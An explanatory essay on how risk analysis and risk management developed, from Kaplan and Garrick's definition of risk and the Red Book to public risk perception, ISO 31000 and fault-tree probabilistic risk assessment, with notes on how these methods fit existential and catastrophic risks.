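# Risk analysis and risk management: how the disciplines developed, and how well they fit existential and catastrophic risks

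## What do risk analysts mean by risk?

Risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Risk management is the procedures that organisations and governments use to act on the findings. Engineers rely on both when they design reactors and aircraft, toxicologists when they set limits on chemicals, and insurers when they price a policy. Since about 2000, a much smaller group of researchers has asked the same questions about events that could kill everyone or permanently cripple civilisation. These fields use quite different methods and do not agree on what "risk" means.

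One of the first acts of the Society for Risk Analysis, a scholarly association for the field, was to set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years, as Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis*. Its final report suggested that each author define the word in his own way, as long as he explained clearly what that way was. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, both consultants, had published their own definition in the first issue of the society's journal, and later writers still either start from it or argue with it.

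### Three questions and a curve

To ask "what is the risk?", according to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, is to ask three things. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the opening question is a scenario. A scenario, its probability and its consequence together make a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

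R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes the i-th scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage, which can have several parts. Kaplan gives the example of a fire or explosion that has a likelihood of 0.01% and would cause $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and some embarrassment.

Suppose a firm owns a warehouse full of solvents. With invented numbers, and money as the only kind of damage, its risk for the coming year might look like this:

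| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill that staff clean up | 0.200 | £10,000 | 0.261 |
| Fire in one bay | 0.050 | £200,000 | 0.061 |
| Fire that destroys the building | 0.010 | £5 million | 0.011 |
| Explosion that reaches nearby houses | 0.001 | £100 million | 0.001 |

The scenarios run from mild to severe and exclude one another. The last column is a running total of their probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotted against the loss, it forms a staircase that descends from 0.261, the chance of any loss at all, to zero beyond £100 million. Each scenario covers a range of events. "Pipe break", for instance, includes breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. Kaplan and Garrick therefore smooth the staircase into a continuous line, which they call the risk curve. The best-known curves of this type came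 from the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear accidents.

### Why the product is not the risk

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results reduces the table to one number, an expected loss of £162,000 a year for the warehouse. No actual year will cost that amount. The firm loses nothing in about 74 years out of 100, and £100,000 of the expected loss comes from an explosion that has a one in a thousand chance of happening in any given year.

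Many people treat probability multiplied by impact as the risk itself. Risk is often represented this way, according to the climate-science glossary reproduced by Switzerland's National Centre for Climate Services (2018). Kaplan and Garrick find the formula misleading and prefer "probability *and* consequence". They object that multiplication makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people has a bad road junction and an old dam upstream. Accidents at the junction kill one resident a year on average. The dam has a one in 10,000 chance of bursting in any given year, which would drown everybody. Both have an expected loss of one death a year, so a council that ranks dangers by expected loss would rank them equally. Yet over fifty years the junction will kill about fifty people, while the dam has a 99.5% chance of killing nobody and a 0.5% chance of destroying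 the town. Their risk curves are also very different. The junction's starts high and falls almost to zero by five deaths in a year, while the dam's stays flat at one in 10,000 out to 10,000 deaths.

Expected loss is useful when losses average out over many cases. An insurer that covers many thousands of warehouses can count on its losses being near the average, but the town, with only one dam, cannot. Similarly, the glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) states that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, but not otherwise.

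Kaplan and Garrick's full definition of risk uses a family of curves rather than just one, because analysts are usually unsure of the frequencies they put into a curve.

### Hazard, chance and ignorance

A hazard is a source of possible harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowing boat but a small one on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. In their notation, removing the probabilities from the triplets leaves the hazard, which is a list of scenarios and damages. The distinction matters in public arguments, where one side may be talking about the hazard ("plutonium is deadly") and the other about the risk ("hardly any will get out").

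Safeguards reduce the risk from a hazard, and Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is in less danger from it. They also conclude that risk is relative to what the observer knows, and that an "absolute risk" always turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk. They give the example of some people in Los Angeles who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, the man would have said no, but the people who knew about the snake would have said yes.

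Kaplan and Garrick reserve the word *frequency* for the result of repeated trials, which can be measured at least in principle, and use *probability* to mean a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. To define the scale, they imagine a blindfolded draw from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has in drawing a number no higher than 632. The same scale can then be used for a horse race or anything else that happens only once.

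Most of the literature draws a related distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is chance variation. Even if the warehouse owner knew the exact long-run rate of fires, he could not predict whether one would happen next year. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as his not knowing the exact rate. More data will reduce his uncertainty about the rate, but he still will not be able to predict which year a fire will happen.

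### Rival definitions

The two international standards that risk managers cite most readily define risk differently. *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) better known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect may be good or bad, so a chance of unexpectedly high sales is also a risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51 and written for people who draft product-safety standards, defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

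Read literally, the ISO 31000 definition ties risk to an organisation's objectives, so harm to outsiders counts only if those objectives include avoiding it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but prefers Guide 51 for the content, because the concern is the safety of people. That preference seems right for any subject in which most of the people at risk are not the ones managing the risk.

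Risk analysts also disagree about whether probability is part of risk itself or only a way of describing it. Aven, in *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, compares eleven definitions and criticizes most of them. ISO defines risk in terms of objectives, and he asks whether that means there is no risk when nobody has defined any. He also rejects a British government definition that equates risk with uncertainty of outcome. A country's road deaths vary little from year to year, so by that definition the risk on its roads is small, even if many thousands die. Aven proposes that risk consists of events and their consequences, together with the uncertainty about them. Under this definition, probability is only a tool for expressing the uncertainty. He argues that people face risk when they drive a car, whether or not anyone has assigned a number to it.

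Terje Aven also led the committee that wrote the Society for Risk Analysis glossary, which follows the same plan. It lists seven acceptable verbal definitions of risk and, separately, ways to measure or describe it. Kaplan and Garrick's triplets appear in the second list, with the warning that none of its entries "can be viewed as risk itself".

This matters because a probability does not always show how much its author knew. An engineer could base a figure of one in 10,000 on decades of records or on assumptions made in an afternoon. In Aven's example, analysts assign a probability of deaths on an offshore platform on the assumption that the structure will withstand a certain load. The structure may fail at a lower load, and the probability does not reflect that possibility. Aven therefore wants every description of risk to include the background knowledge behind the probabilities, and the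 glossary adds a judgement of how strong that knowledge is.

Kaplan and Garrick answer that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability", since probability is meant for handling a lack of data. Their family of curves already records doubt about a frequency, and an analyst who distrusts an assumption can always add its failure as another scenario. Aven replies that no analyst can do this with all the assumptions, and in practice he is surely right. But his request takes little work, because an analyst can keep the triplets and add a note on how good the evidence for each number is. The note becomes more valuable as the evidence gets thinner.

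### From assessment to management

Guide 51 also distinguishes between terms that are often used interchangeably in ordinary speech. Risk *analysis* means identifying the hazards and estimating the risk. Risk *evaluation* means deciding whether the estimate exceeds what is tolerable, and risk *assessment* is the two combined. Risk *management* includes all of this and whatever the organisation then does. However, the Society for Risk Analysis, in *The Emerging Science of Risk Analysis* (2018), uses "risk analysis" for the entire discipline, including management and communication.

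The standard steps are easiest to follow in a small example, such as a primary school that wants to take thirty nine-year-olds to a lake for an afternoon.

1. **Scope and criteria.** The head teacher decides what the exercise covers (the water and the shore, but not the coach journey) and what the school will tolerate. Grazed knees are tolerable. A child in deep water out of an adult's sight is not. Kaplan advises analysts to begin by writing down the "as-planned" scenario, here the afternoon on which everything goes well; the other scenarios are then departures from it.
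2. **Identification.** The staff list the departures. A weak swimmer steps off the shallow shelf, or a child with an allergy meets a wasp. Guide 51 asks for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the list should include the jetty that the teachers will forbid and somebody will jump from anyway.
3. **Analysis.** For each item the staff estimate how severe the harm would be and how probable. Guide 51 breaks the probability into parts: exposure to the hazard (how many weak swimmers, in the water for how long), the hazardous event (one of them goes over the edge), and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm (an adult gets there in time).
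4. **Evaluation.** They compare the results with the criteria. The wasp passes, provided someone carries the child's adrenaline pen. The shelf fails.
5. **Treatment.** Guide 51 gives an order of preference. Best is to design the danger out, by going to a pool with a shallow end. Next come guards, such as a rope along the shelf and a lifeguard. Telling the children to be careful comes last, because they may not listen. ISO 31000's idea of treatment is wider, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that it includes transferring a risk or accepting it. An insurance policy would protect the school's finances and leave the children in exactly the same danger.
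6. **Monitoring.** Teachers count heads during the afternoon and note the near misses, and next year's plan starts from those notes.

Throughout all six steps, the organisation also consults the people affected and keeps records. ISO and ISO/IEC both describe the work as iterative, meaning that the organisation repeats the steps as it learns. The school, for example, can repeat them every summer.

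### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm on a planetary scale. The usual definition of the worst of these, existential catastrophes, goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Their worst outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or do drastic and lasting damage to its potential. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes true. Bostrom's 2013 restatement made clear that "potential" means the potential for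 *desirable* future development.

Extinction is therefore not the only existential risk; a permanent worldwide tyranny could also qualify. A tyranny that lasted ten years would not, and neither would a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. *Calamity Theory*, in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, still objects that he sets the threshold unnecessarily high and so demotes historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class. The scheme is open to that criticism as a moral ranking, but the threshold is useful for risk analysis because the methods described above begin to fail for risks beyond it.

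The first difficulty with existential risks is estimating their probability. As Bostrom (2006) observes in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, no existential disaster has ever occurred, since humanity is still here. There is therefore no record from which to estimate a frequency, only probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, a measure of what somebody knows. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be certain at the time. The uncertainty was entirely epistemic, with no contribution from chance variation, and Aven's question about the strength of the background knowledge matters most in such cases.

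The sixth step of the process also implicitly depends on recovery, which an existential catastrophe does not allow. Bostrom argues that people learned to cope with fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error. A society that has suffered an existential catastrophe either no longer exists or has permanently lost much of what it could have become, so there is no later chance to apply the lessons. For the same reason, it is little comfort that losses average out over many repetitions.

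The third difficulty is in the consequence column, because people disagree about the maximum possible loss. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curves end at a maximum possible damage, which an assessor could roughly estimate for the warehouse. For human extinction, the maximum depends on whom one counts. At a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths a year if only the eight billion people now alive count. If one also counts a trillion people who would otherwise have been born later, the expected loss from the same hazard is over a million lives a year.

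## How did risk analysis become a discipline?

The tools of risk analysis work best on losses that recur, because the trades that invented them dealt almost entirely with such losses. Deisler and Schwing's *History of the Society for Risk Analysis Through the Year 2000* begins with the insurance pools of Phoenician shipowners, who didn't know whose ship would sink but could share the cost when one did. Engineers took up probability much later. According to McDaniels and Small's *Risk Analysis and Society*, Britain specified in 1939 that a commercial aircraft should be 99.999% reliable over an hour's flying, or one failure in 100,000 hours. In 1961 engineers at Bell Labs devised the fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could combine to cause an accident, to check the launch safety of the US Air Force's Minuteman missiles. Nuclear engineers applied the same kind of reasoning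 to reactors in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The engineer Chauncey Starr had asked in 1969 how much risk a society will accept in exchange for a benefit.

For a long time, toxicologists set exposure limits without estimating probabilities. In 1954 the US Food and Drug Administration adopted a safety factor of 100 for hazardous chemicals. Its scientists took the largest dose that had left laboratory animals unharmed, divided it by 100 and treated the result as an allowable daily intake. This method works only if a harmless dose exists. In the 1970s, American regulators assumed that most carcinogens had no harmless dose and that every exposure slightly increased the chance of cancer. They therefore had to estimate the probability that a given dose would cause cancer.

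The question was also becoming urgent. The US National Cancer Institute fed common chemicals to animals, usually at up to the highest dose they could tolerate, and found that many caused tumours. Newspapers reported such results so often that somebody coined the phrase "carcinogen of the week". Even high-school students ran the Ames test, a cheap laboratory screen for substances that cause mutations, and the press reported the foods and household products that failed it as proven dangers. Each federal agency assessed the risk in its own way. In 1977 five of them formed a group to agree on a common policy, and that year the workplace-safety agency also published its own cancer policy. Manufacturers thought it unscientific and set up the American Industrial Health Council to oppose it. Lawsuits followed from all sides, and by the end of the decade government, industry, consultancies and universities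 all employed people who assessed risks for a living.

### A journal in search of an owner

Early risk analysts had no journal for their work. A paper that combined toxicology with statistics and economics didn't fit a toxicology journal, and usually ended up as an internal report that no library held. Robert Cumming, a biologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, spent much of 1979 asking colleagues whether they would welcome a journal of risk assessment. According to Deisler and Schwing, he asked 40 to 50 American scientists, and Lars Ehrenberg, a geneticist in Stockholm, asked about as many in Europe. Nearly everyone said yes, and one laboratory director told Cumming that it was time to stop talking and start acting.

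The Society for Risk Analysis began as an unplanned answer to the question of who should own the journal *Risk Analysis*. Eleven people who met at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington on 1 October 1979 worried that a commercial publisher who owned the journal would also control it, and a scientific society seemed the best alternative owner. The society became a legal entity on 28 August 1980, and the journal's first issue appeared in March 1981.

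The founders wrote that they wanted to bring together specialists who rarely read one another's work, improve the techniques of risk analysis, and apply them to the hazards people face. Cumming's list of subjects ran from engineering and mathematics to psychology, economics and philosophy. In practice, most of the organisers came from government agencies around Washington, and at their first meeting they proposed human health and safety as the journal's main concern. They could not decide whether it should cover how people perceive risk. A workshop on "actual versus perceived risks" accompanied the first annual meeting in June 1981, and by then members were complaining that there were too few behavioural scientists. Some also feared that corporate membership would turn the society into an "industrial tool".

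Thompson, Deisler and Schwing (2005) report in *Interdisciplinary Vision* that the society had grown from 443 paying members at that first meeting to about 2,000 in 43 countries. The journal had printed more than 2,150 papers, spread fairly evenly over the life, physical and social sciences. However, some engineers and specialists in chemical exposure had left to form their own organisations. Those who calculate the risks of reactor accidents and those who study cancer risks still have separate literatures.

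### The Red Book

Congress, meanwhile, wanted to know whether the agencies' assessments were science or politics. At its request, the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee, which reported in 1983. The report's title was *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, but almost everyone calls it the Red Book, after its cover. It divides the assessment of a health risk into four steps. Suppose a solvent has leaked into a town's well. With invented numbers, the steps would go as follows:

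1. **Hazard identification** asks whether the substance can cause the harm at all. Rats that ate large amounts of the solvent developed tumours, so the analysts assume that it can cause cancer in people.
2. **Dose-response assessment** asks how the chance of harm changes with the dose. The analysts draw a straight line from the rats' doses down to zero. Its slope is a lifetime cancer probability of 0.01 for each milligram that a person takes in daily per kilogram of body weight.
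3. **Exposure assessment** asks how much people take in. The water contains 0.007 milligrams per litre, so an adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two litres a day takes in 0.0002 milligrams per kilogram.
4. **Risk characterization** combines the answers. Multiplying 0.0002 by 0.01 gives each resident a two-in-a-million chance of cancer from a lifetime of drinking the water. Among 50,000 residents, the expected number of extra cancers is 0.1.

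Deciding what to do about the town's well is risk management, which involves cost, law and politics. But the risk estimate itself relies on an assumption, the straight line. The rats' doses were thousands of times larger than the residents', and an experiment that could detect a two-in-a-million effect would need millions of rats. A toxicologist who believed that the body can repair small amounts of damage would draw a line that reached zero at a dose higher than the town's, and would report no risk. The committee accepted that choosing between such assumptions is partly a matter of policy. It asked the government to set out its choices in guidelines beforehand, so that officials could not pick whichever line suited them in a particular case.

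The Red Book committee wanted regulatory agencies to keep risk assessment distinct from risk management, so that an official who had already decided to ban a chemical could not adjust the assessment to match. It left both tasks within the agencies, although people often remember the Red Book as having separated scientists from decision-makers. The committee rejected the American Industrial Health Council's proposal for a central panel of scientists outside the agencies. William Ruckelshaus, who returned to run the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1983, adopted the committee's scheme at once. Deisler and Schwing add that many scientists disliked the agency's default assumptions and took them as a challenge to produce better evidence, which was a useful side effect of publishing the assumptions.

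### The challenge from social science

In the same month as the society's first annual meeting, researchers from several countries met near Vienna to discuss how governments decide where to put dangerous plants. Kunreuther and Ley collected the papers in *The Risk Analysis Controversy* (1982). The West German official whose ministry paid for the meeting wrote in the preface of a "diminished confidence in experts' statements on risk", and several contributors gave reasons for it. Christoph Mandl and John Lathrop compared assessments of liquefied gas terminals and found that experts had used different definitions of risk for the same problem. Some gave the probability of a disaster without mentioning its consequences. At the other extreme, an assessment might describe the worst credible accident without giving its probability. Joanne Linnerooth, who followed a dispute over a terminal in California,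 concluded that such analyses served to support one party's case. Kunreuther and Ley noted that a consulting firm has a reason to tell clients what they want to hear.

Psychologists were finding that the public's judgements of risk, which experts tended to dismiss as ignorance, had a logic of their own. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, who worked in Oregon, started the *psychometric* studies, so called because they measured attitudes on numerical scales. In a study they published with two colleagues in 1978, members of the local League of Women Voters and their spouses rated thirty activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns, on nine seven-point scales, such as how voluntarily people run the risk and how well scientists understand it. The researchers averaged the ratings and used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find which scales rose and fell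 together.

Two clusters of characteristics explained most of the differences in how people rated hazards. Slovic's summary of the research, published in *Science* in 1987, covers 81 hazards and 18 scales. The first cluster, which he called *dread*, is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once and endanger people who do not benefit from them. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to do their damage. Nuclear reactors scored high on both and bicycles low on both, while handguns were dreaded but familiar. Dread had more influence on people's judgments than unfamiliarity did. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

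The League's members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty items, while a panel of experts ranked it twentieth. The League ranked X-rays twenty-second, and the experts ranked them seventh. The experts' rankings largely followed annual deaths, but the League's did not. Ignorance of the death tolls can't fully explain the difference, because the League's members also guessed that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. Many of them guessed that it would kill ten thousand people or more in a disastrous year. If the list had included the town's old dam and its bad road junction, the experts would have ranked them by expected loss, and the public would have worried about the dam. Kaplan and Garrick would have had little reason to call that worry irrational, since they objected to treating expected loss as the risk.

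The public's guess about a disastrous year could still have been far too high. The early studies also used small, unrepresentative samples, and averaging people's answers hides disagreement. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, later argued that when individual ratings are used instead of averages, the scales explain only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk.

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why Americans had become so frightened of pollution when they were living longer than ever. They argued that every society faces more dangers than it can worry about and selects the ones that support its way of life. People in hierarchies fear disorder, people who live by the market fear its collapse, and small egalitarian groups fear contamination, which they can blame on big institutions. At the meeting near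 Vienna, Wildavsky and Michael Thompson proposed a similar general theory, in which each group perceives the risks it wants to see, whatever the physical measurements. The theory may well explain why some people campaign about solvents and others about crime, but it cannot show whether a solvent causes cancer. Environmentalists reasonably objected that Douglas and Wildavsky had explained their fears without checking whether the fears were justified.

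The German sociologist Ulrich Beck went further in *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. He argued that industrial societies now quarrel over who must bear the dangers they produce, as they once quarrelled over wealth. Nobody can see or smell radiation, so people must rely on experts to know that they are in danger, and whoever defines the risk has power over them. Beck concluded that risks and perceptions of risk are "one and the same". In a podcast from the University of Stavanger, Terje Aven replies that this does not make sense. He accepts a weaker claim, which he credits to Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, that the *results* of an assessment are a social construction because analysts choose the assumptions and the measures. Aven has the stronger argument, since the rattlesnake in Kaplan and Garrick's mailbox would have bitten the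 man however safe he felt. But somebody chose the straight line in the solvent assessment, so Aven's concession applies to every number that depends on it.

In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and their colleagues tried to combine the physical and social sides of risk in a framework called *the social amplification of risk*. An accident sends out signals, which journalists, officials and campaigners strengthen or weaken as they pass them on. People respond to the version that reaches them by selling houses, boycotting products and demanding new laws, and those reactions do further damage. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 killed nobody directly, yet it led to stricter rules on where utilities could build plants and was costly for the whole industry. The opposite happens with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes many lung cancers without much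 public alarm. Critics disliked the word "amplification" because it implies that society distorts a correct signal, which usually turns out to be the experts' estimate. The framework also predicts little, since it does not specify in advance which accidents society will amplify. It did give analysts a reason to count people's reactions among an accident's consequences.

### The 1996 reply

The National Research Council took up these criticisms in *Understanding Risk* (1996). Many agencies had come to treat the Red Book's last step as only a summary of the scientists' finished work, written for the people affected. The committee thought this came too late, because a clearer summary would not help if the analysts had answered the wrong question.

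The committee recommended an *analytic-deliberative* process, in which analysis alternates with discussion and the people affected take part from the start. In the town with the contaminated well, residents might point out that the assessment assumed an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, and ask about babies on formula milk, who drink much more water for their weight. Others might ask why the leaking tank is in the poorest district. The analysts could then calculate the babies' risk and map exposure by district, and the residents might respond with further questions. Residents would not decide technical matters such as the slope of the dose-response line. In effect, the committee accepted the social scientists' argument about which questions to ask and who should ask them, but kept the Red Book's standards for the answers.

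This division of labour is sensible for a well, where the affected people are few enough to meet in a school hall. It is harder to apply to a hazard that could reach everyone, including people not yet born, because somebody has to choose who will represent those who can't take part.

### Risk management for everyone

Until the 1990s, risk management was mostly a set of separate specialities for reactors, chemicals, insurance and finance. In 1995 the standards bodies of Australia and New Zealand published AS/NZS 4360, the first national standard for managing risk of any kind. Its steps were close to those the school followed for its trip to the lake, and a bank or a hospital could use them as easily as a mine. The risk matrix, which had older, military roots, spread along with the standard.

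Accountants came to risk management separately. COSO, a committee of five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, was formed in response to fraudulent financial reporting. In 2004, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, it published a framework for *enterprise risk management*, in which a company manages all its risks together, under its board's supervision, instead of leaving each to a department. The framework started from the company's objectives, which it sorted into strategy, operations, reporting and compliance, with no separate category for harm to outsiders.

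ISO 31000 followed in 2009, modelled on the Australian and New Zealand standard. Its companion, IEC 31010, listed 31 techniques for assessing risk, including fault trees and matrices. A shorter edition of ISO 31000 appeared in 2018 and put more emphasis on senior management, and a second edition of IEC 31010 came out in 2019. The catalogue entry for BSI's *Risk management. Guidelines* (2018), the British edition of ISO 31000, describes it as "tailor-made for any organization", though a standard for any organization is not tailor-made in the usual sense. Related specialised standards have multiplied. JSA's *ISO/TC 262（リスクマネジメント）規格開発動向* (2025), a list from the Japanese standards body, includes guides to business travel, legal risk, emerging risks, and youth and school trips.

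ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 31000, but the second, published in 2018, remains current. The revision began in October 2024, and ISO's schedule gave 1 March 2026 as the end of the comment period for the committee draft. In June 2026 ISO still listed the document as a committee draft, and a draft for public comment has to come next. For the 2018 edition, about a year passed between that stage and publication, so the new edition will probably not appear before 2027.

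### Does it reduce risk?

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, published the best-known attack on this kind of risk management in his 2004 pamphlet *The Risk Management of Everything*. He argues that organisations have become preoccupied with *secondary* risks, above all the risk of being blamed. An auditor who fears a lawsuit writes an opinion with so many qualifications that nobody can rely on it. Staff spend their time documenting that they followed the procedure. This protects the organisation if something goes wrong, but it does not make that less likely and may even distract staff from the original risks.

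Power returned to the subject after the banking crisis, in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009). The banks had risk committees, written limits on risk-taking and thorough records. Each bank had looked at the threats to its own objectives, but the losses spread through the connections between banks, which no single bank was managing.

Defenders mostly answer that Power describes bad practice. ISO 31000 tells organisations to build risk management into their ordinary decisions, and ISO does not intend it for certification, so in principle organisations have no certificate to hide behind. That defence is inadequate, because a method that people misuse so regularly has something wrong with it. Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes gave a better one in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2012, using the example of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA. Independent experts on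 a review board there challenge the project engineers' designs. The meetings are uncomfortable, and the engineers leave with problems they must fix.

Robert Hoyt and Andre Liebenberg (2011) estimated that the stock market valued American insurers with enterprise risk management about 20% more highly than those without it. Well-run insurers may be more likely to adopt it, although the study tried to correct for that. Even if enterprise risk management does raise share prices, that benefits the owners, and Power never denied that the procedures serve the organisation. His objection is strongest where outsiders bear most of the harm, because the organisation can then protect itself well and leave them exposed. The review board shows that formal procedures can do better, but only if somebody independent has the authority to send the engineers back to work.

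### Is risk analysis a science?

In editorials in the first issue of the field's journal, *Risk Analysis*, Cumming and the physicist Alvin Weinberg denied that risk assessment is a scientific method in the traditional sense. Weinberg had coined *trans-scientific* for questions that one can ask of science but that science cannot answer, such as how often a very rare accident will happen. McDaniels and Small quote a later historian of the field, Rob Rechard, who called risk assessment a "hybrid discipline" that makes existing knowledge available to decision-makers. They also worry that a unified discipline might lose the variety that made the subject worth studying.

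In *Risk Analysis Foundations*, Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015) argue that risk analysis is a science, although they warn that not all of them agree with everything in the paper. They point out that the field has journals, conferences and professorships, but this is weak evidence, since theology has them too. Their better argument distinguishes knowledge about particular risks, such as the side effects of a drug, from knowledge about how to describe, assess and manage risk in general. The field borrows most of the first kind from disciplines such as medicine and biology, but no other discipline is responsible for the second. For instance, work on whether expected loss is a good measure of risk applies equally to drugs and dams.

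Aven and colleagues propose judging whether an individual risk assessment is scientific by its usefulness, soundness, reliability and validity. An assessment is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it describes what the analysts meant to describe. Aven and colleagues concede that assessments meet these criteria to varying degrees. The gas-terminal studies would have failed on reliability, because their results depended on which analysts were hired.

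Other critics doubt that general principles are much use. Aven says he has met several safety researchers, mainly social scientists, who think practitioners should define risk however suits their work. He calls this the *pragmatic* perspective and considers it anti-scientific. His example is a risk manager in the Norwegian oil industry, whom Torgeir Haavik and colleagues quoted in 2023. Norwegian practice had adopted a definition of risk much like Aven's own, but the manager said it was just another way of describing probability multiplied by consequence, and that the choice was "not very important". Aven takes this as proof that practitioners need teaching. A reviewer of one of his papers thought the manager was not necessarily wrong.

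The answer depends on which risks the manager had in mind. He mentioned leaks, people getting stuck in equipment, and damaged tools. Losses from broken tools average out over a company's many wells, so the two definitions lead to much the same decisions about them. But the definitions may lead to different decisions about a blowout that destroys the platform, which the manager may never see in his career.

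## How do engineers calculate the chance of a major accident?

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to calculate the frequency of a rare accident from the frequencies of the more common failures that would have to combine to cause it. An oil company, for example, has probably never had a blowout that destroyed a platform, so it cannot estimate that risk from its own accident records, but it can use its records of valves that stuck and alarms that failed to sound. Nuclear engineers developed most of the method in the 1970s, and it has since spread to spacecraft and chemical plants.

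### From failed parts to accident frequencies

A vessel in a hypothetical chemical plant explodes if it overheats. A main cooling system keeps the temperature down, and if that fails, either of two backup pumps, A and B, can cool the vessel alone. All the figures in this example are invented.

The analysis starts from an *initiating event*, a disturbance that the safety equipment must handle. Here it is the failure of the main cooling system, which happens once in 100 years. The engineers then draw an *event tree*, which branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. If pump A starts, the vessel stays cool and that branch ends safely. If pump A fails, the branch splits again at pump B. Only one path leads to an explosion, and its frequency is that of the initiating event multiplied by the probability that both pumps fail.

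Engineers calculate that probability with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes, whereas an event tree works forwards from a disturbance to its outcomes. The branches of a fault tree meet at OR gates, where any one input is enough to produce the output, and AND gates, where all the inputs must occur. Pump A delivers no water if its motor does not start (6 in 10,000 attempts), *or* if somebody has left its valve shut (3 in 10,000), *or* if it has no electricity. It has no electricity only if the grid is down (1 in 100) *and* the emergency diesel generator does not start (1 in 100), which together have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Adding the three probabilities gives 10 in 10,000, so the pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Pump B has the same figures.

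If the pumps failed independently, both would fail on one demand in a million, and the vessel would explode once in 100 million years:

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000 per year

That answer is wrong, because both pumps depend on the same grid connection and the same diesel. Engineers can catch the mistake by joining the two fault trees and listing the *minimal cut sets*. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines these as the minimal combinations of component failures that produce the failure at the top of the tree. A combination is minimal if every failure in it is needed to produce the top failure.

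| What stops both pumps | Times per million demands |
|---|---|
| Grid down and diesel does not start | 100 |
| Neither motor starts | 0.36 |
| One motor does not start, and the other pump's valve is shut | 0.36 |
| Both valves are shut | 0.09 |

The pumps fail together about 101 times in a million demands, so the vessel explodes about once in a million years. That is a hundred times the earlier estimate, although only a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause. The owner can also see from the table that adding a third pump on the same supply would make almost no difference, while adding a second, independent diesel would make explosions more than fifty times rarer.

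Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. A shared diesel appears on the plant's drawings, but other shared causes don't. *WASH-1400*, a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly (Bartel 2016). Fire is another shared cause. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators had to improvise repairs to the systems they needed to shut the reactor down. Where engineers can't trace every link, they estimate from past experience what fraction of a component's failures will also disable its duplicate.

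### Curves for uncertain frequencies

The figures for individual components are uncertain, often by a factor of ten, so engineers give each figure a range of values, with a probability for each value. A computer picks a value at random for every component, calculates the accident frequency, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible frequencies.

Kaplan and Garrick built this into their definition of risk. They replaced the single probability in each triplet with a distribution:

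R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

Here φᵢ is the long-run frequency of scenario sᵢ, and pᵢ(φᵢ) expresses how strongly the analyst believes in each possible value of φᵢ. Each set of frequencies gives a different risk curve, so the analyst draws a family of curves and labels each with a degree of confidence. The analyst is 95% sure that the true curve lies on or below the one labeled 95%.

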